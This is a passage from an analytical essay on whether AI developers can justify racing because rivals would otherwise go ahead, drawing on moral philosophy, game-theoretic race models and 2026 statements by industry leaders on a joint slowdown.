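Often, though, the chance is small and the possible effect is large. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but one in 25 triggers an order. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore causes, on average,

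1/25 × 25 = 1 extra chicken

to be raised and killed. Kagan thinks that many cases in which an act seems to make no difference work like this.

Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, replies that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that others have a chance so tiny that we can ignore it in practice. This is a good reply on behalf of one shopper among millions, but it doesn't help AI developers much. Only a few companies compete at the frontier, so one company's launch could easily make a rival bring its own forward.

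### Selling tear gas

In September 2014, the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on peaceful pro-democracy protesters. Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought tear gas from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, James Christensen calls this reasoning the inconsequence argument and examines what a seller would have to know for it to hold.

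A sale makes no difference only if other suppliers can deliver the same quantity at the same time, their governments don't block the sale, and they don't charge more. If Britain sells more cheaply than its competitors, the buyer can spend the savings on more weapons. In 2015 the British government let a firm sell Hong Kong unlimited amounts of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. Christensen points out that a government can't plausibly claim to know that sales make no difference if it doesn't know how much it has allowed a firm to sell.

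An AI developer would similarly have to show that a rival would offer a model just as soon, and that it would be as capable, as cheap and no safer. If the rival would have taken another six months, the developer's release gives everyone six months less to prepare. This case is much easier to make about products already on sale than about a rival's plans. When Anthropic argued in June 2026 that other models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, it could at least test those models.

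Christensen also distinguishes sellers who would sell only if the sale made no difference from those who would sell regardless. Both can use the same excuse, but only the first group would stop if their competitors did. Some developers have put a condition of this kind in their safety frameworks, with clauses that tie their precautions to what rivals do.

Finally, some contributions replace each other while others add up. In a shorter essay, *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen observes that a regime that buys a set of weapons from one state won't buy the same set from another, but any number of states can offer to sell. He thinks each offer is a further insult to the regime's victims. AI companies make both kinds of contribution. A customer who signs up with one company may cancel a subscription with another, but each company's research and training runs add to what the others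 are doing. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore a better excuse for selling a model than for advancing the technology.

### The arithmetic of a careful entrant

A developer can justifiably claim to make things better by joining the race only if it is more careful than its rivals, has a real chance of displacing one of them, and does not do more harm than good by speeding everyone up.

Suppose that a catastrophe is 15 per cent likely if we lead the development of powerful AI and 30 per cent likely if a rival does. Suppose also that by entering we get a 20 per cent chance of taking the rival's place. If we stay out, the risk is 30 per cent. If we enter, it is

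0.20 × 15 + 0.80 × 30 = 3 + 24 = 27 per cent.

So our entry removes 3 percentage points of risk. But a new competitor may also make everyone hurry, which leaves less time for testing. If the hurry adds more than 3 points, our entry is a net loss. In general, entry lowers the risk only if

q × (r − c) > s

where q is our chance of displacing the rival, r is the risk if the rival leads, c is the risk if we lead, and s is the risk we add by speeding things up.

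In this example we are twice as safe as the rival but remove only a tenth of the risk, because we will probably not win. If we have misjudged ourselves and the true risk with us in the lead is 25 per cent, the gain shrinks to 1 point. Karnofsky warned that people tend to believe their own system is the safe one, so an entrant should expect its estimate of c to be too low. There is also no gain if the company we displace is as careful as we are.

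The calculation also assumes that the rival's system stops being dangerous once we are ahead. If the rival builds it later anyway, and the two risks are independent, the risk when we lead is

1 − (0.85 × 0.70) = 40.5 per cent,

and the total risk after we enter is 0.20 × 40.5 + 0.80 × 30, or 32.1 per cent. In that case we have made things worse even without speeding anyone up. This is a pessimistic assumption, since a leader with a safe system might help to contain the rival's. But the entrant needs some account of how coming first would do that.

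Defenders of careful developers often answer that a company can do good without winning. A company at the frontier can speak to governments with more authority, adopt safety practices that competitors then copy, and do safety research that requires the strongest models. If this influence took another 2 points off the risk, our entry would be worthwhile as long as the hurry it caused added less than 5. These benefits are plausible, but they need evidence, like the rest of the calculation. They depend on the company supporting rules that would bind it too, rivals following its example, and the research being work that outsiders could not have done.

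*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a company that feels forced to charge ahead "should be begging world leaders to put an end to the suicide race". It also argues that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing's management played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people, yet both companies are still giants of their industries. If carelessness is an advantage, a careful entrant is less likely to displace a careless leader, and q is lower than the entrant hopes.

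Even if entering is the best thing the company can do, it leaves a 27 per cent risk of catastrophe, which hardly any public would knowingly accept. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post by Simeon explains that a company might race anyway because it may conclude that each extra percentage point of influence over the future adds only 0.03 points to the risk of doom, partly because someone else might cause the disaster if it didn't. He doubts that anyone can persuade such a company that racing is against its interests, but thinks it would be much easier to convince governments and the public not to tolerate a 10 per cent risk.

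### Who is to blame?

Parfit's draft separates what would be right if we knew all the relevant facts from what is right given what we have reason to believe, and bases blame on the second. A developer that had good reason to think its entry would lower the risk might be blameless even if it turned out to be wrong, while one that entered for the money and happened to lower the risk would deserve little credit.

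So "I am not to blame" requires a belief that the evidence supports. Christensen describes an official who approves an arms sale without looking at the evidence, which would have shown that the sale made no difference. The official still seems to act wrongly, because anyone selling weapons to an oppressive regime should presume that selling them will do serious harm until they have checked. A developer that thinks its product could kill billions of people has at least as strong a duty to check. It would need to examine how its rivals would behave without it, not just say that they are less careful.

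The belief must also be the developer's real reason for going ahead. One way to check is to ask what would make the developer stop. If it would carry on even after learning that its rivals had stopped or were more careful, it can't use their behaviour as an excuse.

### If everyone makes the argument

Every developer can use the race argument at the same time. Suppose there are five, and each goes ahead because it expects the other four to. All five predictions are correct and nobody stops, even if all of them would have preferred that none went ahead. Parfit's draft allows for this result, in which each person does the best thing available given what the others do, but together they do worse than they could have.

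If all five developers believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong. Simeon's post describes how a developer that worries mostly about misuse, and believes it is more moral than its rivals, will conclude that it should race. Even if its motives are good, racing makes accidents more likely.

Asking "What if everyone did that?" does not refute the race argument. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks we have to include in the question every detail that affects the outcome. Here, the question becomes what would happen if every developer went ahead in cases where its rivals would do so regardless. The answer is then the same as for a single developer. If we leave out what the others will do, acting on the answer can be disastrous. A nuclear power that disarmed because it would be good if everyone disarmed might be destroyed.

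So a developer may be right to go ahead even though its rivals give the same justification. But when it knows that most people who reason this way must be overrating themselves, it should trust its own reasoning less. Glover also considers the worry that if many people accepted such subtle justifications, they would bend them to suit themselves. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he answers partly that those who understand the justification could keep it secret. AI developers can't keep the argument secret, because they use it to defend themselves in public.

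### A prediction that helps to fulfil itself

A developer that goes ahead because it expects its rivals to do so gives those rivals a reason to go ahead too. They may cite the developer's entry as proof that holding back is pointless, and the developer's prediction comes true partly because the developer acted on it. Glover calls this kind of feedback a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency. When fewer people buy the currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer people buy it.

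The 3-point gain in the invented figures depends on the rival being certain to go ahead. Suppose instead that the rival is certain to go ahead if we enter but only 90 per cent likely to if we stay out, and that there is no danger if nobody goes ahead. Staying out then carries a risk of 0.90 × 30, or 27 per cent, the same as entering, so the gain disappears even before we count any harm from speeding up.

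Entry can be a mistake even if it has no effect on the rival's decision. Let p be the chance that the rival goes ahead. If we stay out, the risk is 30p. If we enter, it is 27p + 15(1 − p), because we would lead alone if the rival held back. Entering is better only when

30p > 27p + 15(1 − p),

which means that p must be greater than 15/18, or about 83 per cent. With these figures, then, a developer needs to be quite sure that its rivals would go ahead without it. Whether real rivals would is a question of fact.

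One reply is that rivals have already made up their minds. Williams thought other chemists had probably settled their views on weapons work, whatever George did. This seems reasonable for a small company that joins late, but less so for a leading developer, whose results show others what is possible and what it might be worth. Another reply is that restraint may not spread either, because rivals may take the customers. Glover admits that we often can't tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will move.

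To be justified, a developer's restraint has to do some good. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that the wish to express concern or be part of a worthy group can't by itself explain why someone should make a sacrifice that seems useless, since people could express concern just as well by holding up a banner. But she also thinks an act can help bring about a result without deciding it alone. One company's pause might do this by giving governments more time or making it easier for a second company to pause.

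### Acts that are wrong whoever else would do them

Some critics think nobody may race to build AI that could cause human extinction, even if adding a more careful developer to the race would, by some calculation, lower the risk. They reason that if several people are planning to murder the same man, the one most likely to fail still has no right to try. Glover calls a similar idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's view that a brave man can refuse to take part in lies even if he can't keep them out of the world.

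Glover objects that people who follow this principle may keep themselves blameless while others suffer as a result. He has in mind Williams's other case, in which a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim kills one, and the villagers beg him to accept. Christensen notes that many philosophers who think consequences are not all that matters still believe Jim may shoot, partly because the man he kills would have died anyway.

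Killing the villager seems harder to justify when only Jim stands to gain. In Victor Tadros's version, the soldier means to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it for him. The victim is no worse off, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill him. A developer makes a similar excuse when it releases a dangerous model for profit on the grounds that a competitor would have done so next month. The developer is less guilty than Jim, because it doesn't intend anyone's death, but it still profits from a danger to others and does nothing to reduce it.

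A developer that enters the race to lower the risk is more like Jim in the original case, but has a weaker justification. Jim knows that nineteen people will live, and the people in danger want him to act. The developer expects a small improvement, based on its own uncertain estimates, and hasn't asked the people it puts at risk.

Defenders of a strict rule against racing can also appeal to consequences. Competitors tend to overrate themselves, so a fixed rule may lead to better results than letting each developer weigh the consequences for itself. Critics usually reply that if only careful developers obey the rule, only careless ones will be left in the race. The rule does the most good when enough developers follow it, which depends partly on how strongly competition pushes them to race.

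## Does competition force developers to race?

Premise 3 of the race argument is that rivals will release comparable systems whatever any one developer does. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. We can use it to work out what would have to be true for competition to leave developers no real choice, but not to predict whether a particular company will release its system.

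### One table, two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. The invented numbers below show how well each does, with A's result first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| A races | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 4 each, although each would have got 10 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each developer does better by breaking it.

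These numbers leave out the danger. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both developers with nothing. Every result that involves racing is then worth half as much on average:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 1, 6 |
| A races | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A still does better by racing (2 against 1). But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (10 against 6). This is a coordination game known as a stag hunt, and it has two stable outcomes, in which either both race or both hold back. A will hold back without being forced to, but only if it expects B to do the same.

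How confident must A be? Let p be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe and q the chance, in A's opinion, that B holds back. A expects 10q + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) from holding back and 12(1 − p)q + 4(1 − p)(1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better when

q > (1 − p) / 5p.

Fear of catastrophe can make up for a lack of trust between the developers. If p is 20 per cent, A needs to be 80 per cent sure that B will hold back, but if p is 50 per cent, A needs to be only 20 per cent sure. If p is below one in six, no amount of trust is enough, and the developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

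Fear of disaster can prevent a race only if both developers share it. If developer A puts the risk at 50 per cent and developer B puts it at 10 per cent, B will race whatever A does. A, knowing this, will race as well, even though it considers the race disastrous.

The second table also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) varies this assumption in a similar game, in which each side decides whether to let AI improve itself. If each racer adds its own risk, a moderate risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a high risk makes racing a bad choice even for the racer. If the second racer adds no risk, the same high risk produces a stag hunt. The second table behaves in much the same way if each racer has its own 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. When B races, A expects 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from holding back and 0.4 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.64 from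 racing, so A does better by holding back.

Writers on AI often pick one of these games without measuring the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI systems handle such conflicts, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that racing can be rational for each developer even though a catastrophe would hit the winner as hard as everyone else. It does not estimate the probabilities or payoffs that determine whether the argument is right.

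### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race that later researchers still refer to. In it, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

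A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity, from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s. The extra risk of disaster costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which has a chance of 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

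e × s / μ = 1 / n, or s = μ / (e × n),

with s staying at 1 if the formula gives more than that. This is why more teams mean more danger. Each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but it gains just as much by cutting a corner.

More knowledge can also increase the danger. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
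|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to have a chance of winning. When every team's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with two fully informed teams drops from 42 to 23 per cent.

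Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. If capability matters little and enmity is low, a race can be safer when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own.

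In the model, a new entrant can also add a lot of danger by making others hurry. With everyone's capability public and the same values of e and μ, a third team raises the risk of disaster from 42 to 53 per cent. That team is no more careful by nature than the other two, so a safer entrant might do less harm.

The model can't show that developers are bound to race, because it doesn't include the option of stopping. The teams decide only how safely to race. They also decide only once, and can't respond to what the others do.

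### Rivals who can watch and respond

Real developers compete for years. Suppose A and B play the original prisoner's dilemma every month, and each month's result counts for 90 per cent as much as the previous month's. If both keep holding back, each gets 10 a month, which is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If A races and B responds by racing from the next month on, A gets 12 once and 4 a month afterwards, which is worth 12 + 36 = 48. So A does better by holding back, even though racing would give it a higher score in any single month.

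This depends on B noticing that A is racing. If A could race in secret for 14 months before B responded, racing would be worth about 102 to A, so A would race.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyse this kind of rivalry between two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full pause to a full race. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster can strike only while the leading firm's technology is beyond what that knowledge can handle. It can then happen at any time, and it ends both firms' profits for good.

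A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. What the firms do depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. They cannot sustain a pace that matches safety progress.
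- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms would prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race forever.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not. Even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by slowing for a while.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slowed down while its rival raced lost only about 1.5 per cent of its expected profit, but that still made racing the more profitable response.

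In the low-risk region, both firms expect more profit from racing together than from pacing together, so their race is not a prisoner's dilemma. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits. A risk low enough for the two firms to accept may be far too high for everybody else, and in that case the public can't expect the firms' self-interest to slow them down.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Pacing is also easier to start before safety has fallen far behind. Once it has, the leader keeps racing even where pacing would otherwise be stable, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while remaining exposed to disaster.

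Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a new system, some time after building it. In the middle region, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough, because a firm that races in secret builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out and responds. In the low-risk region, pacing fails however short the delay. In the high-risk region, it can survive any delay, though a joint race also remains possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, report on their unreleased systems.

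They assume that a system creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face shows that an unreleased system can be dangerous, since OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage. An unreleased system can also create profit if its developer can use it to speed up its own research.

To outsiders, a developer that spends six months privately testing a finished system looks much like one that is racing in secret. Longer testing before release could therefore make rivals more suspicious, unless someone they trust can tell them what the developer has built and what it is doing with it.

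### What if a rival will never stop?

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, examines two firms that cannot restart once they stop. In the model, the danger comes from pushing the technology forward, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and have no reason to continue alone.

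If news travels slowly enough, racing forever also becomes a stable outcome, and it leads to certain disaster. Outcomes in which both firms stop are still possible.

Distrust can make a race inevitable. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, two rational firms race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to follow if it stops. At intermediate levels of trust, both may stop immediately or both may race until disaster. When trust is high, they will probably stop. If the odds that the rival is rational are twice the threshold for high trust, the chance that two rational firms both race forever is at most one in four.

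More transparency does not always help such firms. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and a continuing race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units to reach its rival, rational firms may still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they keep racing until disaster, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

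Such slight trust can be enough for the same reason as in the worked table. In this example, racing is so dangerous and stopping together so valuable that it is worth gambling on even a small chance that the rival is sensible.

Information also increased the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, but the teams there learned about each other's capability and could use that knowledge only to take more risks. Firms that can respond to each other may use similar knowledge to keep an agreement. Whether openness helps therefore depends on whether developers can still change course after learning about each other.

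### A common rule or one company's restraint

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between racing and acting together. He models three developers during a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable, while 5 per cent goes to safety research. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

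Racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer and maximises their joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk is 5.8 per cent. If the rule also applied to developers that spent 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

Most of the figures for racing are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements, not measurements. He assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and calculated how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to do so. Only the results for the common rule follow from the model. If the risk under racing is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule reduces it to 3.8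 per cent. If the risk is below about 12 per cent or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no prize can produce a race at the assumed speed.

The mechanism is more informative than the totals. Another month of delay usually gives safety research time to reduce the danger, and a developer accepts the delay if the reduction is large enough. Under the common rule, a month has to reduce the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 per cent, which is the monthly discount rate. For a racing developer the figure is

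3 × 0.25 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3 per cent,

or 33 times as much. The 0.25 is multiplied by three because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The 7.5 comes from the contest, since a month's delay gives rivals a better chance at the prize.

In Gan's model, no single percentage is the contest's true share of the extra risk, because the contest and developers' neglect of some of the hazard they create reinforce each other. The share therefore depends on which is corrected first. Removing the prize for speed first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the fall that the common rule achieves. If each developer is first made to count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and the contest explains only 39 per cent of the total fall. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the risk under racing starts at 25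 per cent.

If one developer alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Gan stresses that this reduction is only 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. Still, a company that could lower the risk by 18 percentage points on its own could hardly say that holding back makes no difference.

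But most of that reduction comes from Gan's assumption that each developer contributes a third of the total hazard when all three go at the same speed. Even if the two rivals didn't slow down, the risk would still fall to about 61 per cent, because one source of danger would have almost disappeared. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger instead depends only on the most advanced system, so a developer in second place that stopped would not reduce it directly.

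Safety audits do not slow the developers in Gan's model either, because they leave the reward for speed unchanged. He applies this to the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for audits but no speed limit. If audits made every developer raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing developers would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Combining the same safety work with a common rule would reduce the risk much more.

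Adding competitors raises the risk, from 53 per cent with two racing developers to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. More competitors usually raise the risk in the model of Armstrong and colleagues too. But if all developers published their capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so they would slow to the common rule's pace. Gan points out that in practice developers publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing also helps foreign rivals.

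Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each developer would gain by breaking it. This follows partly from how he set up the game. His developers choose a fixed research share and can't respond when a rival speeds up, so the threat of a renewed race can't deter anyone from breaking the pledge. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that threat sustains restraint. Gan's figures therefore apply to developers that can't see or respond to each other in time, and may be too pessimistic for others.

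### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran an imaginary company against one rival and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe move advanced the company one step, while an unsafe move advanced it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff.

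The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction came true. Players did choose the unsafe move more often in the 10 per cent version, but the researchers added that version later.

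They then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival. Among players who had just made a safe move and were in an average position, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. This fits the coordination game, in which people race because they expect others to. But the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered.

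The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often, but the effect was significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). This effect applied to rounds after both players had been safe. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate instead suggested that players were more likely to take risks when they were ahead.

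The game was also designed as a race, in which the unsafe move earned more in every round whatever the rival did, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore did not test whether people hold back when racing could ruin everyone. Their results are a reason to look for copying among real developers, but they are not evidence that competition makes recklessness inevitable.

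### Which game are developers playing?

Premise 3 is true as stated only if some rival would race even after we held back. Rivals behave this way in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, "whatever we do" is false, because rivals' choices depend on what they expect us to do.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on how the dangers combine. If every racing developer adds its own risk, holding back reduces the danger unless it makes the others race harder. If only the most advanced system matters, a developer in second place may be right that stopping would change nothing, but the leader would be wrong to claim this. None of these models supports the stronger claim that holding back makes things worse. In the second table, a developer whose rival is racing gains by joining in (2 instead of 1), but the chance of catastrophe stays at 50 per cent. The stronger claim requires a developer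 with safer methods than its rivals, and none of the models includes one.

Whether competition forces developers to race depends on several facts. One is how likely they think it is that racing will ruin them too, since a developer that worries only about harm to other people has no selfish reason to stop. Another is how much a lead is worth and how long it lasts. If customers can easily switch to a later product, a developer loses less by holding back. A third is how soon rivals would notice a secret advance, and whether they could still catch up by then. One serious competitor that would race under any circumstances can also be enough to keep the others racing.

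Statements by developers' leaders give a hint about which game they are playing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing when its rivals pause, so his answer fits the coordination game. Amodei said he would also prefer such a pause, but this is less revealing because players in both games prefer joint restraint to a joint race. He added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither man had to give anything up by saying he favored a pause, and what their companies do when a rival slows down would be much better evidence.

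## Would rivals really go ahead?

Premise 3 contains two predictions: that rivals can soon build a comparable system, and that they will release it even if we hold back. There is plenty of evidence about what rivals can build, but much less about what they would do if we held back, because no leading company or country has stopped long enough to find out.

### How close are the American companies?

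The leading American developers are usually a few months apart, and they keep overtaking each other. In January 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, chaired a discussion between Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Davos. She recalled that Google DeepMind had seemed to lag behind OpenAI a year earlier. Google had since caught up and OpenAI had declared a "code red", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

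Competitors also develop similar dangerous abilities quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in September. The two companies grade their models differently, so the five-month gap is only a rough measure. It still suggests that if a developer cancels a release, a competitor will probably offer something similar within a year.

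It is harder to tell whether the competitor would go ahead regardless. While Anthropic was limiting access to its Mythos models, OpenAI also limited access to its models with strong cyber skills, which might mean that one developer's restraint encourages others to show it. But Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the US government also restricted OpenAI's models, after having Anthropic's taken off the market in June, so OpenAI may have been responding more to officials than to Anthropic's example.

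### Would they stop if everyone else did?

In an interview at Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis about a joint pause that would cover only the development of bigger models, to let regulation and society catch up. He answered "I think so" and added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

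In 2023 Hassabis had refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He objected that only the signatories would stop and that nobody would monitor them. He also thought chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so a lone programmer might be able to build something very powerful as soon as it ended. Chang's question assumed everyone would take part, but it did not address Hassabis's worries about monitoring and chips.

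Amodei told Minton Beddoes that he too would like more time. When she suggested he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. But if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, what remained would be "a question of competition between me and Demis", and he was very confident they could work that out. If he is right, commercial rivalry alone doesn't force American companies to race, so the commercial version of the race argument depends on the national one.

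Support for slowing down grew during the year. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to make a joint slowdown possible. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that, after Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right", and Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down. Parekh also lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters.

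Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed slowing down, according to the Chinese commentator Fang (2026) in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great are the dangers of AI?"). Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, but Meta develops AI models itself, so an agreement among the willing companies would leave out at least one large rival.

Premise 3 is about what these leaders would do if a single competitor held back, a question they mostly did not address. They said they would slow down, or consider it, as part of a wider effort, and none promised to follow one company's example.

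The leading laboratories' behaviour does not settle whether they would go ahead either. On 4 June Anthropic called on them to slow down or pause together, and on 9 June it released Fable 5. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) takes this as a sign that leading firms won't slow down voluntarily, and points out that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public three days before its appeal. But Anthropic had proposed a joint pause with compliance checks, so it broke no promise by carrying on when the others did, although a company that never meant to stop would have behaved in the same way.

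For American companies, premise 3 is probably true if "whatever we do" means "even if we alone hold back". It is much weaker if "whatever we do" includes proposing a limit that applies to everyone, since most of the important rivals say they want one.

### How far behind is China?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts the gap at "at least several months" and calls such estimates necessarily uncertain. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article from November, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. Ahmed attributes the pressure on Chinese developers partly to American chip export controls and partly to a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

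Chinese state media describe a closer contest. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Yet *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) had already cited a fall from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so the two figures can't come from the same measure. These percentages compare test scores and can't be converted into a lead in months. If two models both score above 90 per cent, the better one may be far ahead on harder work that the test leaves out. Anthropic and China Daily also have an interest in how large the gap appears, since Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and the Chinese government wants to show that the controls don't work.

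The gap in computing power is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. One leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some of it can't run in parallel, so Parrack estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. (This is what we would get if speed rose with the square root of computing power, since √3.5 ≈ 1.9.)

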